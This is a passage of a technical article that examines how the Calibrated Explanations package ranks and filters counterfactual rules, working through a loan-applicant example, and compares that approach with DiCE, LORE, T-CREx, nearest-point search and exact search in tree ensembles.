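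For rules that a user adds by hand, the code subtracts the average prediction for three probes on the applicant's own side of the new boundary, instead of the base prediction. Suppose the applicant adds "income > 45" and the rule's probability is 0.462, the same as for "income > 40". The probes are percentiles of the calibration incomes up to 45, which are 25, 29 and 36. If the model gives 0.864 for the first and 0.591 for the other two, their average is 0.682. The code records a change of −0.220, although the real difference from the base prediction is −0.129. The new rule would rank third, ahead of "lives with family", when it should tie with "income > 40". Users who add rules can avoid this error by comparing the probabilities directly.

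The ranking also affects which conjunctive rules the program builds. To build rules that change two features, it combines the five highest-impact single-feature rules with the other rules. It doesn't try pairs in which both rules rank lower than fifth, unless the user raises the limit. By default, it builds only one rule for each pair of features, using the first combination of values it reaches.

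According to the Calibrated Explanations package's guide to reading explanations, the rules appear with the highest absolute weight first, and the plots use the same rankings. For counterfactual rules, the printed table follows this order, but the default plot now uses a different formula (covered below). To plot the rules in order of impact, the user has to set `rnk_metric` to "feature_weight". Despite its name, this option sorts by the change for each rule, not by the feature average from the 2023 paper.

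### Why the top rule may not change the decision

The guide also suggests finding the change that makes the most difference by looking for the largest swing in probability that comes with an acceptable change to the feature. In the loan example, the rule "income < 28" has the largest swing, but it makes refusal more likely, so it is useful only as a warning to an applicant who wants the loan. The second rule in the list is the first that would help.

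This happens because impact measures distance, not direction. It can happen only when the base prediction is fairly uncertain. To see why, let $p$ be the base probability of the predicted class in a two-class model, so $p > 0.5$.

- A rule that changes the predicted class has to bring the probability down to 0.5 or lower, so its impact is at least $p - 0.5$.
- A rule that weakens the prediction without changing the class has an impact below $p - 0.5$.
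- A rule that strengthens the prediction can't raise the probability above 1, so its impact is at most $1 - p$.

Rules that change the class therefore always rank above rules that only weaken the prediction. They also rank above every rule that strengthens it when $p - 0.5$ is greater than $1 - p$, that is, when $p$ is greater than 0.75. In that case, if any rule in the list changes the class, the first one does. Below 0.75, a rule that strengthens the prediction may rank above one that changes the class. For example, the loan applicant's probability is 0.591, so a rule needs an impact of only 0.091 to change the class, while a rule that strengthens the refusal can have an impact of up to 0.409.

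The order is thus least helpful for people close to the decision boundary, for whom a single change is most likely to alter the decision. Impact also doesn't account for how large or difficult a change would be, which some other methods consider when choosing counterfactuals.

### Counter-, semi- and super-factual rules

One solution is to separate the rules by direction before ranking them. According to Ecosyste.ms, the release that renamed the rules also added filters for this. For a model with two classes, the filters compare the probability of the originally predicted class with two numbers, 0.5 and the base prediction:

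| Category | Probability of the predicted class under the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-factual | 0.5 or lower | Changes the predicted class |
| Semi-factual | Above 0.5 but below the base prediction | Weakens the prediction |
| Super-factual | Above the base prediction | Strengthens the prediction |

These definitions are looser than the usual ones. Strictly, a counter-factual is the smallest change that changes the class, and Löfström and colleagues describe a semi-factual as the largest change that leaves the class the same. The filters check only the resulting probability, not whether the change is the smallest or largest possible.

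The boundary is always 0.5, so if the bank's threshold is lower, the filters can label a rule counter-factual even though the bank would still refuse the applicant.

A fixed boundary causes a worse problem with three or more classes, where the predicted class can have a probability below 0.5. Suppose a model predicts "refer to a loan officer" with a probability of 0.45, ahead of "grant" and "refuse". The code applies the two-class test, which treats lower values as strengthening the prediction when the base is below 0.5. It would therefore label a rule that reduces the probability of "refer" to 0.30 as super-factual, although the rule weakens the prediction. Users of such models can catch these errors by checking the probabilities before relying on the labels.

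### Rules whose interval includes 0.5

If a rule's interval spans 0.5, it is unclear which class the altered case belongs to. Löfström and colleagues call such rules "potential". In the loan example, "lives with family" has the interval $[0.35, 0.55]$. Its merged probability of 0.458 suggests that the applicant would get the loan, but a probability at the upper end of the interval would still mean refusal.

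According to the 2024 paper, every rule of this kind is both counter-potential and semi-potential, because the true result could lie on either side. The current code instead uses the merged probability to choose one category. It would return "lives with family" as a counter-factual rule if the user included potential rules, but never as a semi-factual one.

A rule can also be super-potential, meaning that its merged probability is above the base prediction even though its interval extends below 0.5. This is possible only for fairly uncertain predictions. The highest merged probability for an interval that starts at 0.5 is that of $[0.5, 1]$, which is

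$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.5 + 1} = 0.667$$

Lowering the start of an interval also lowers the maximum value it can merge to, so no rule can be super-potential if the base prediction is 0.667 or higher. A super-potential rule is possible for the loan applicant, whose base prediction is 0.591. For example, a rule with the interval $[0.45, 0.95]$ would merge to 0.633 and appear to make refusal more likely, but the interval's lower end, 0.45, would mean approval.

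Users can exclude potential rules. This makes sense for someone who needs a dependable change of class, but it might remove the only rule they could act on.

### Ensured rules and the Pareto filter

Two further filters use the width of the interval. An ensured rule has a narrower interval than the base prediction, so the model's probability is less uncertain for the altered case than for the original. The code is slightly more lenient than this definition and also accepts intervals of equal width. The base interval in the loan example is 0.10 wide:

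| Rule | Interval | Width | Category | Ensured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing = owns | [0.30, 0.34] | 0.04 | Counter-factual | Yes |
| Housing = lives with family | [0.35, 0.55] | 0.20 | Counter-potential | No |
| Income < 28 | [0.85, 0.95] | 0.10 | Super-factual | In the code only |
| Income > 40 | [0.44, 0.48] | 0.04 | Counter-factual | Yes |

Löfström and colleagues present ensured rules as a way to learn how to reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. Their example is a doctor who uses a model to decide whether a patient has cancer and wants to know how to make the answer more certain. This overstates what the rules can do, because the narrower interval belongs to a hypothetical patient with a different feature value, and the prediction for the real patient is as uncertain as before. An ensured rule helps the doctor only if the value can change, or if it was missing or wrong and a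 new measurement might correct it.

The Pareto filter, one of five filters listed in Calibrated Explanations' *Alternative explanations and ensured filters*, compares the rules with each other instead of with the base prediction. The user may want a higher or a lower probability, so the filter removes a rule only if other rules are better for either goal. One must have a lower probability and a narrower interval, and another must have a higher probability and a narrower interval.

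In the loan example, the filter removes only "lives with family" and keeps the other three rules. Owning a home gives a lower probability of refusal than living with family (0.327 against 0.458), with an interval one-fifth as wide. An income above 40 gives a marginally higher probability (0.462) than living with family, but also has a narrower interval. The filter does not account for the possibility that the applicant may be able to move in with family but unable to buy a home.

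The user can replace interval width with the number of features a rule changes. A rule that changes two features is then kept only if its probability falls outside the range of the single-feature rules' probabilities. This is a useful way to shorten a list of conjunctive rules, because it keeps the more complicated ones only when they achieve something no simple rule does.

### Ranking by probability and uncertainty together

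Filters can still leave too many rules, so the 2024 paper also introduced a new ranking formula, the ensured ranking. It gives each rule the score

$$\text{score} = (1 - |\lambda|)(1 - U) + |\lambda| \times \begin{cases} -P & \text{if } \lambda < 0 \\ P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $U$ is the width of the rule's interval and $P$ is the probability of the class predicted for the original case. The user chooses the ranking weight $\lambda$, between −1 and 1. Its size determines how much the probability counts compared with the uncertainty, and its sign determines whether high or low probabilities are better. The rule with the highest score comes first.

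For "housing = owns" with $\lambda = -0.5$, the score is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.04) - 0.5 \times 0.327 = 0.317$. The table gives the scores of all four rules for five weights.

| Rule | λ = −1 | λ = −0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing = owns | −0.327 | 0.317 | 0.960 | 0.643 | 0.327 |
| Income > 40 | −0.462 | 0.249 | 0.960 | 0.711 | 0.462 |
| Housing = lives with family | −0.458 | 0.171 | 0.800 | 0.629 | 0.458 |
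| Income < 28 | −0.864 | 0.018 | 0.900 | 0.882 | 0.864 |

An applicant who wants the loan should choose a negative weight. With −0.5, owning a home comes first and an income below 28 comes last, which is a much more useful order than the one by impact. The higher income also moves ahead of living with family, because their probabilities are almost equal and the interval for the higher income is much narrower. With −1, the intervals have no effect on the order, and living with family is just ahead again.

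Löfström and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.5 because they assume that users looking for ensured rules generally want to strengthen the prediction. The package now uses this formula and weight by default when it plots counterfactual rules. For the refused applicant, the default plot therefore starts with the fall in income, followed by the rise in income, home ownership and living with family. Someone who reads the plot from the top as a list of suggestions would begin with the worst one. The recommendation suits a doctor who wants to confirm a diagnosis better than a person who wants to overturn a decision.

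A high score doesn't guarantee low uncertainty. In the 2024 paper's example of California house prices, the model estimates the probability that a price is below a chosen threshold. With a weight of 0.5, the top rules raised this probability a lot but made it slightly more uncertain. The paper presents the third rule as the better choice for someone who wants less uncertainty. At this weight, an increase of 0.10 in the probability cancels out an extra 0.10 of interval width. Probabilities tend to dominate the score because they often vary more from rule to rule than widths do.

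Uncertainty can also lower a rule's score twice. A wide interval moves the merged probability towards 0.5, which reduces the score of a rule that would otherwise be far on the side the user wants. The formula then deducts the interval's width. The shift towards 0.5 is small for most rules. "Lives with family", the least certain rule in the example, has a midpoint of 0.450 and a merged probability of 0.458.

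In Calibrated Explanations' *Source code for calibrated_explanations.utils.helper*, the ranking function's description defines $\lambda$ as the weight of the uncertainty, but the formula multiplies $\lambda$ by the probability. The plotting code follows the description, so when a user asks for a ranking by "uncertainty", the program sets $\lambda$ to 1, which sorts the rules by probability and ignores uncertainty. To put the most certain rules first, the user has to choose the "ensured" ranking with $\lambda$ set to 0.

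Conjunctive rules can make any of these rankings repetitive. In another example from the 2024 paper, a model classifies a wine, and Löfström and colleagues list the ten rules that most increase the probability of the predicted class. The condition that chlorides are below 0.04 appears in four of the ten, once alone and three times with another condition. The authors take this as a further sign that the feature matters, but it is weak evidence because a combined rule includes the effect of each of its parts. One strong condition will usually bring several combinations to the top with it, so the four rules are better read as one finding with three variations.

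### Reading two published plots

Two plots of counterfactual rules in the 2023 paper show what a user has to work out from the list. Each row has a condition on the left, the case's current value on the right, and a bar for the probability interval under that condition.

The first plot is for the diabetes patient, whose base probability of diabetes is about 0.6. Glucose and age have the largest effects. The rules for higher glucose and higher age raise the probability, which makes them super-factual in the later terminology, while the rule for glucose below 152.5 lowers it. A doctor who wants to reduce the patient's probability has to check which side of the base prediction each bar lies on, because the rules are ranked by the size of their effect regardless of its direction.

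The doctor should also be cautious about the glucose rule, because its result is borderline even though its condition looks definite. In the factual explanation of the same patient, a glucose value above 106.5 contributes 0.11, so the average probability for values of 106.5 or lower is about $0.60 - 0.11 = 0.49$, barely below the boundary. The rule for glucose below 152.5 also covers higher values, for which the model probably predicts a higher probability of diabetes, so its average is unlikely to be much lower than 0.49.

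The second plot is for a member of the US Congress whom the model confidently classifies as a Republican. Each vote has only one alternative, so the feature weight and the change for each rule are the same size, and both sorting methods give the same order.

The first rule reverses the member's vote on the "physician-fee-freeze" proposal and changes the prediction to "Democrat". The second rule makes the prediction much less certain without clearly favouring either party, so it would now be classed as a potential rule. Several of the others change the probability or its uncertainty considerably, but the prediction remains "Republican". Almost all the votes support the original prediction, so reversing one usually weakens it.

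This plot is easier to read than the first because the base probability is high. Rules that strengthen the prediction can raise the probability only a little, and the rule that changes the class comes first, as it must when the base is above 0.75. A user can stop at the first rule that leaves the class unchanged, because no later rule will change it. For the diabetes patient, stopping there could miss a rule that changes the diagnosis.

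## How other methods choose the alternative values

Calibrated Explanations takes alternative values from the calibration set and reports the prediction each one leads to. In most other methods, the user names the class they want, and the program searches for a change to the case that produces it. These methods usually prefer the smallest change to the case, whereas Calibrated Explanations ranks first the rule that changes the prediction most.

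### The nearest point with the wanted output

Wachter and colleagues treated the search for a counterfactual as an optimization problem. For a case $x$, a model $f$ and a wanted output $y'$, the counterfactual is the altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes an output far from the target $y'$, and the second penalizes distance from the original case. The program solves the problem for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves it again until the output is close enough to $y'$. This search can get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result.

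Their distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. The 14 calibration incomes in the loan example have a median of 37 and a MAD of 11, so a raise of 11 counts as a distance of 1. Dividing by the MAD makes features with different units comparable. Extreme values barely affect the MAD. Without the applicant who earns 120, it would fall only from 11 to 10, while the standard deviation of the incomes would fall from 25 to 14.

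Adding absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged. If a program can reach the desired output by moving one feature two units or two features one unit each, the absolute differences sum to 2 either way. The squared differences sum to 4 for the first option and 2 for the second, so a program that minimizes them would tend to choose many small changes, which are harder to explain.

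The choice of distance greatly affected the counterfactuals when Wachter and colleagues explained a model of law students' first-year grades. With unscaled squared differences, one counterfactual raised the student's previous grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, and another lowered it from 3.7 to −1.6. With absolute differences divided by the MAD, the counterfactuals for all five students in the example changed entrance exam scores and left grade-point averages the same.

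Categorical features cause a further problem because this kind of search moves through a continuous space. In the law school data, race was either 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeping the nearer result. This is manageable for one feature with two values, but five categorical features with four values each would need $4^5 = 1{,}024$ runs, compared with 15 probes in Calibrated Explanations.

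For both black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, which is evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since a smaller change to other features may have been enough. A method that tries every alternative category would test race directly for each student.

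A nearest counterfactual also lies as close to the decision boundary as the search allows. In a second example, about diabetes, the target risk score was 0.5, and all three published counterfactuals scored 0.51. A small error in the model could put such a case on the other side of the boundary, and the method gives users no interval to show this uncertainty.

### The nearest income compared with a threshold rule

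The loan applicant from the earlier sections earns 32 and has a probability of refusal of 0.591. Suppose this probability stays the same up to an income of 35 and is 0.462 at any higher income. The nearest income that changes the class is then just above 35, a raise of about 3. Calibrated Explanations gives the rule "income > 40", which requires a raise of more than 8. The lowest income it tests on that side is 47.

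If the probability dropped at 43 instead of 35, the nearest income that changes the class would move to just above 43. The rule and its probability would stay the same, because the three probes (47, 54 and 67) lie above both points. An income of 41 would then satisfy the rule's condition, but the model would still predict refusal.

A rule's threshold can therefore be higher or lower than the point where the decision changes. The nearest counterfactual identifies this point correctly if the search succeeds, but it gives no information about higher incomes. If the model went back to predicting refusal above 50, the nearest counterfactual would stay the same, while the probes at 54 and 67 would raise the rule's probability.

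### DiCE: a varied set of altered cases

The nearest change may be one that the person can't make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore proposed a method, known as DiCE, that returns several altered cases at once. For $k$ cases $c_1, \dots, c_k$, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(c_i),y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

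The first two terms serve the same purpose as those in the nearest-point search. The third rewards diversity, measured by the determinant of a matrix of similarities. For two cases with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. It is 0 when the cases are identical ($s = 1$), 0.75 when they are a distance of 1 apart, and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so moving them further apart soon adds little.

DiCE also treats the decision boundary differently. Any probability above 0.5 for the wanted class counts as a valid counterfactual, but the output term of DiCE's loss falls to zero only when that probability reaches about 0.73. If we treat the calibrated probabilities in the loan example as the model's own, owning a home raises the probability of approval to 0.673, which changes the class but still carries a penalty of 0.28. DiCE therefore tends to go past the boundary when doing so adds little to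 the rest of its loss.

For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. Mothilal and colleagues considered a distance based on how common each category is, but decided that it would not reflect how hard the change is. For example, a new degree takes years of work no matter how many people have one. However, the 0-or-1 distance oddly treats moving from renting to owning as the same size of change as moving from renting to living with family.

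During the search, DiCE represents each categorical feature as one number per category, lets each number vary continuously between 0 and 1, and adds a penalty that pushes them to sum to 1. It then picks the category with the largest number. For example, if the search ends with 0.5 for "owns", 0.4 for "rents" and 0.1 for "lives with family", DiCE returns a home owner. The model last scored a blend of the three categories, so it may assign the home owner a different class from the one the search reached.

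DiCE can change any number of features, and its loss does not count how many change. Afterwards, it takes the numerical features that changed only slightly and restores their original values one by one, as long as the counterfactual's predicted class stays the same. Users can also set limits, such as a maximum income, or specify which features may vary. The loss scores the set of counterfactuals as a whole, so it doesn't rank them individually.

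Closeness and diversity conflict, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that no method can maximize both. Newer methods still measure diversity with a determinant, including those in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) and *GradCFA* (2026). They also add a plausibility term, which favours altered cases that resemble real data.

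### LORE: rules from a local decision tree

An altered case is a single point, so it doesn't show how much its values could vary without changing the class back. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which returns rules instead:

1. Generate about 1,000 artificial cases similar to the real one. A genetic algorithm does this by repeatedly mixing and mutating copies of the case and keeping the best. It aims for equal numbers of cases with the original class and with the other class.
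2. Fit a decision tree to these cases, using the classes that the model gives them.
3. Find every branch of the tree that ends in the other class, and count the conditions on it that the real case doesn't meet.
4. Return the branches with the lowest count as counterfactual rules.

In the paper's example, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. Four branches of the tree end in approval. The clerk fails only one condition in two of them, where one requires an income above 900 and the other requires a different job. LORE discards the other two branches because the clerk fails two conditions in each. LORE can also turn a rule into a specific case by moving the value just past the threshold, here to slightly more than 900.

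LORE ranks branches by their number of conditions and ignores the size of each change, so a branch that required an income of 90,000 would rank the same as the one that requires 900.

LORE's thresholds come from cases similar to the applicant's, which is an advantage over a discretizer that uses the same cuts for everyone. But they describe the tree, which only imitates the model. On two data sets, about criminal recidivism and German credit, the tree gave the original case the same class as the model 94.2% and 92.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, LORE explained a prediction the model hadn't made. Calibrated Explanations avoids this error because it runs every probe through the model.

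LORE, like LIME, generates its artificial cases partly at random, so two runs can produce different rules. In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, a group that includes several of LORE's creators, also list sensitivity to settings and the amount of computation required among the problems of such methods.

### T-CREx: rules that cover a region

A rule can also describe a whole region of cases. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx, which accepts a region only if it contains at least a share $\rho$ of realistic cases and the model gives the wanted class to at least a share $\tau$ of the cases inside it. If one acceptable region lies inside another, T-CREx keeps the larger.

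Suppose the model's decisions for the 14 calibration applicants match the recorded ones, and $\tau$ is 0.9. The region "income > 40" contains six applicants, all approved, so it passes the second test. The region "income > 28" contains ten, of whom eight are approved, so it fails. If $\tau$ were 0.8, the larger region would pass, and it would replace the smaller one if the program considered it. The refused applicant, who earns 32, is already inside that larger region, so the rule would recommend no change.

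The candidate regions come from the splits of a decision tree or forest that T-CREx trains to imitate the model over the whole data set. For a given applicant, it ranks them by

$$\text{cost} = \text{number of features to change} - \text{share of cases in the region}$$

The share is never more than 1, so it mostly affects the choice between rules that change the same number of features. Bewley and colleagues favour well-populated regions because they expect these to be easier for people to reach. T-CREx also computes "metarules", which describe the groups of people for whom each rule has the lowest cost. An auditor could use these to compare the changes that different groups would have to make.

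A region rule includes the features that must stay within a range as well as those that must change, which is useful because a person's other features may change while they work on one. But the 90% in such a rule is a share of other people, who may differ from the applicant in many ways. "Income > 40" may work for nearly everyone in the region and still fail for an applicant with an unusual credit history. The corresponding rule from Calibrated Explanations covers fewer possibilities, but it is tested on this particular applicant.

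The table compares the methods so far.

| Method | How many features may change | Must the class change? | Source of the thresholds or values | Ranked by | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Explanations | One, or more on request | No | Cuts and percentiles in the calibration set | Change in probability | An interval for each rule |
| Nearest point | Any number | Yes, if the target is another class | The point where the search reaches the target | Distance | None |
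| DiCE | Any number | Yes | A search that favours going past the boundary | No order within the set | None |
| LORE | As few as the tree allows | Yes, in the local tree | Splits of the local tree | Number of unmet conditions | None |
| T-CREx | Any number, but fewer is better | For a share $\tau$ of the region | Splits of a tree or forest for the whole data set | Number of changes, then coverage | Only the minimum share $\tau$ |

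### Exact search in tree ensembles

The nearest-point search and the original DiCE follow the model's gradient, which measures how its output responds to tiny changes in a feature. This doesn't work for tree ensembles, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their output stays constant until a feature value crosses a split in one of the trees, and then jumps.

The same property makes an exact answer possible. If a forest splits income only at 28, 35 and 43, it treats all incomes between 35 and 43 identically, so a program has to consider only four ranges. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) frames the problem as choosing one such range for each numerical feature and one category for each categorical feature. A solver then finds the combination that gives the wanted class with the smallest change. The thresholds come from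 the model itself, and fractional categories can't occur.

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, made this kind of search practical, with solutions in seconds for forests of 100 trees. They also tested feature tweaking, an older approximate method. On the six data sets where it found counterfactuals, the total distance to those counterfactuals was between 1.4 and 31.7 times the minimum, so a user would have overestimated the change they needed.

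*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) sped up the search by dividing the feature space into boxes within which the forest's prediction is constant. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the closest box with the wanted class. For a forest of 100 trees, preparing the boxes took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes, and finding each counterfactual then took a few hundredths of a second or less.

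They also tested a version of DiCE that samples altered cases instead of following gradients. It found no valid counterfactual for 1.0% to 16.6% of cases, depending on the data set, and the average distance of those it found was up to 4.8 times the minimum. The distance comparison is slightly unfair because DiCE gives up some closeness for diversity, but the failures are a weakness because a valid counterfactual existed in every one of those cases.

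An exact solution to the distance problem may still describe a very unusual person. Parmentier and Vidal observed that forests make fairly arbitrary predictions where there are few data, and a search for the nearest point tends to find points in those regions. They therefore added a constraint based on an isolation forest, which detects outliers by how few random splits it takes to separate a case from the rest. On a credit card data set, the constraint raised the number of counterfactuals that passed this test from 0 to 20 out of 20, but it also raised their average distance from the original cases from 0.03 to 0.56.

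In the 2026 comparison by Khouna and colleagues, 70% of the unconstrained counterfactuals for credit card data were plausible, and the share ranged from 18% to 96% across ten data sets. The result depends on the set-up as well as the data. Calibrated Explanations does not test for plausibility, so it may pair a new value with values of other features that rarely occur with it.

### Choosing among several counterfactuals

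Even choosing only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes often leaves a tie. In *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, Lim, Prade and Richard (2025) studied 12 data sets with only categorical features and found that a case had on average between two and six such counterfactuals. Their counterfactuals are real cases from the data with a different class, ranked first by the number of features that differ and then by "counterfactual power", the number of nearby cases that the same counterfactual could also explain.

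Their small example has eight people, each with a predicted risk of reoffending. Two low-risk people each differ from a medium-risk man on two features. One of them is also within two changes of two other people whose risk isn't low, so her power is 3. The other is within two changes of only one other person whose risk isn't low, so her power is 2 and she ranks second.

This rule usually picked a single winner for more than 80% of cases, and the winner's power was on average at least 20% above the runner-up's. Lim and colleagues report that the winners usually scored better than randomly chosen minimal counterfactuals on three quality measures. Two of these, capacity and universality, are shares of nearby cases with a different class or with the original case's class. Counterfactual power is calculated from many of the same cases, so the ranking partly selects for the measures used to evaluate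 it.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether the winners relied on relevant features, using artificial data in which only two to six of the 20 features affected the class. On average, the winners changed less than 60% of the relevant features. This figure doesn't establish their conclusion that the winners don't focus mainly on relevant features, because changing one relevant feature may be enough to change the class, and the figure leaves out how many irrelevant features also changed.

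Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, propose considering the path to a counterfactual, as well as the counterfactual itself, when choosing one. Two counterfactuals at the same distance from the original instance can have very different paths, and the method lets users compare the properties of these paths.

The choice of ranking can define the whole method. Amgoud and Cooper consider methods that always return an explanation, use only values the case doesn't already have, and always change the class. They prove that any such method is equivalent to taking the top of some ranking of the possible explanations. Ranking by impact is not equivalent to any of these methods, because its top rule can leave the class unchanged.

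Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, compare class-changing counterfactuals with rules that guarantee a bad outcome, such as "everyone who rents and earns less than 30 is refused". They prove that any such rule that covers a given person must mention at least one feature from each of that person's counterfactuals. For the loan applicant, owning a home and earning 47 each change the class on their own, so any rule that guarantees this applicant's refusal must mention both housing and income. Rules that only weaken or strengthen the prediction, without changing the class, don't support this inference.

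## What the definitions imply that the rules can miss

Calibrated Explanations changes one feature at a time, averages the results for numerical features, and passes every score through a calibrator fitted to real cases. Each choice hides some of the model's behaviour or makes some rules less reliable. Most of these effects follow from the definitions alone.

### Effects that need two changes

Suppose the bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant's income is above 40 and their debt is below 10 (both in thousands). A refused applicant has an income of 32 and a debt of 15. The table shows the probability of refusal after four possible combinations of changes.

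| | Debt stays at 15 | Debt falls to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Income stays at 32 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Income rises to 54 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A method that changes one feature at a time never reaches the bottom right cell. Raising the income alone makes no difference, and neither does reducing the debt alone, so the package drops both rules. The model uses only income and debt, but someone who reads the list might conclude that it ignores them. The missing rules show only that income has no effect while the debt stays at 15, and that debt has no effect while the income stays at 32.

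A conjunctive rule could cover this case by changing both features at once, but the code from Calibrated Explanations builds conjunctive rules only from rules already in the list, and it stops if the list is empty. Income and debt have no rules of their own here, so the code has nothing to pair, even if it is allowed to use more than the top five rules. This is an inference from reading the code, not from running it on such a model.

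Few real models would keep the score at exactly 0.90 after one of the changes. A random forest would probably give 0.89, and the package keeps a rule however small its effect. Income and debt would then both be in the list, but probably ranked too low for the code to combine them unless the user raised the five-rule limit.

Even then, the code may build the wrong rule, because by default it keeps only the first combination of values for each pair of features. It goes through the features in the order of the data set and takes the rule for lower values before the rule for higher ones. If income comes before debt, the first combination includes "income < 28", and the code skips "income > 40 and debt < 10" as a duplicate. The problem does not arise for an applicant in the lowest income bin and the highest debt bin, who has only one rule for each feature.

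Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a search that can find combinations of changes even when no single change has an effect. It keeps a queue of sets of features to change, starting with the empty set. At each step it takes the set whose changes give the current decision the lowest score and tries adding each of the other features to it. When a set reverses the decision, the search removes any features that weren't needed. Income and debt would both enter the queue despite having no effect alone, and the search would find the pair as soon as it tried adding features to either one. By default it stops after 30 steps, so it can still miss sets in a model with many features.

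The simplest way to test a pair of features that the user already suspects is to copy the case, change both values and use the package to compute the calibrated probability. Knowing which pair to suspect is difficult, because 25 features form 300 pairs.

### Changes that disappear in calibration

A change that moves the score within one flat step of the calibrator has no impact. In the eight-case calibration set from the first section, moving the score from 0.41 to 0.59 leaves the interval at $[1/3, 2/3]$, which merges to 0.500, so the change produces no rule. Moving the score from 0.59 to 0.61 does produce a rule, even though the change is one ninth as large, because it crosses a step and the interval becomes $[2/5, 2/3]$, which merges to 0.526.

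The calibration data contain no evidence that cases with a score of 0.59 turn out differently from those with a score of 0.41, so leaving out the rule is defensible if the user wants to know about outcomes, but harder to defend if they want to know what the bank's software will do. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a raw score above 0.5, and a higher income would lower an applicant's score from 0.55 to 0.47. The bank would then approve the loan, but the calibrated interval would stay the same, so the package would make no rule.

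Flat steps can also create joint effects that the model doesn't have. Suppose the higher income lowers the score by 0.08 and a smaller debt lowers it by 0.10, whatever the other feature's value. Separately, they bring the score from 0.55 to 0.47 and 0.45, which are on the same step as 0.55. Together they bring it to 0.37, where the interval is $[1/3, 3/5]$ and the merged probability is 0.474. The two features don't interact in the model, but after calibration neither has an effect without the other. The package can't build the conjunctive rule because neither feature has a rule to start from.

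The eight-case set exaggerates the problem, since larger calibration sets usually have narrower steps. But many of the data sets on which Löfström and colleagues tested the method have only a few hundred cases, and the calibration set is only part of each.

### Averages that hide a threshold

A numerical rule averages three probes, so it can hide a change of class that happens at only one of them. Take a refused applicant with a base interval of $[0.85, 0.95]$ and suppose the three probes for "income > 40" give these results:

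| Income tried | Probability interval | Merged probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | [0.88, 0.92] | 0.885 |
| 54 | [0.58, 0.62] | 0.596 |
| 67 | [0.28, 0.32] | 0.308 |
| **Rule: income > 40** | **[0.58, 0.62]** | **0.596** |

The rule suggests that the applicant would still be refused with a higher income, but the model would approve the loan at an income of 67. The filter for counter-factual rules would leave this rule out because its average is above 0.5, so a user who asked only for changes that reverse the decision would never see it.

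The interval is also misleading. Its width, 0.04, is the average width of the three probes' intervals and doesn't reflect the differences between their probabilities, which span almost 0.6. The narrow interval makes the rule look very certain, and the rule even counts as ensured because the base interval is 0.10 wide. A narrow interval on a numerical rule means that there was fairly little uncertainty about the probability at each probe, not that the probability is about the same throughout the range.

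Averaging affects conjunctive rules even more. A rule about two numerical features averages over all nine combinations of their probe values. Suppose the model requires an income above 50 and a debt below a limit that only one of the three debt probes meets. Two of the three income probes (54 and 67) are high enough, so two of the nine combinations lead to approval. If the probability of refusal is 0.10 for those two and 0.90 for the other seven, the rule's average will be 0.72, and a combination that would get the applicant approved will look like a slight improvement.

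Löfström and colleagues accept that a numerical rule need not describe the smallest change that makes a difference. The rule may also fail to show that any change on that side makes a difference, so their concession is too narrow. The remedy takes little computation. Running the model separately at the three probe values shows whether its outputs agree, and running it at a few more values in between will locate the threshold.

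### Large effects that don't change the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that a list of feature weights can't explain a decision, even if the weights are correct. They define an explanation as a set of features for which changing all of them reverses the decision but changing only some of them does not. They compare these sets with the weights from SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added to the case.

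Their examples use three yes-or-no features, all of them on, and a system that decides "1" if the score is at least 1. In one example the score is

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

which is 22 for this case. SHAP gives $A_3$ a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 6 each, so $A_3$ appears to matter most. But switching it off lowers the score only to 2, which is still enough for the same decision. In fact, $A_3$ never affects the decision, whatever the other features are. The only set that meets both conditions is $A_1$ and $A_2$ together.

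One could instead compute the weights for the decision, ignoring the size of the score. This correctly gives $A_3$ a weight of 0, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues found two other scoring functions with exactly the same weights and quite different logic. The last column of the table, which is not part of their comparison, lists the output that single-feature rules would give, leaving calibration aside.

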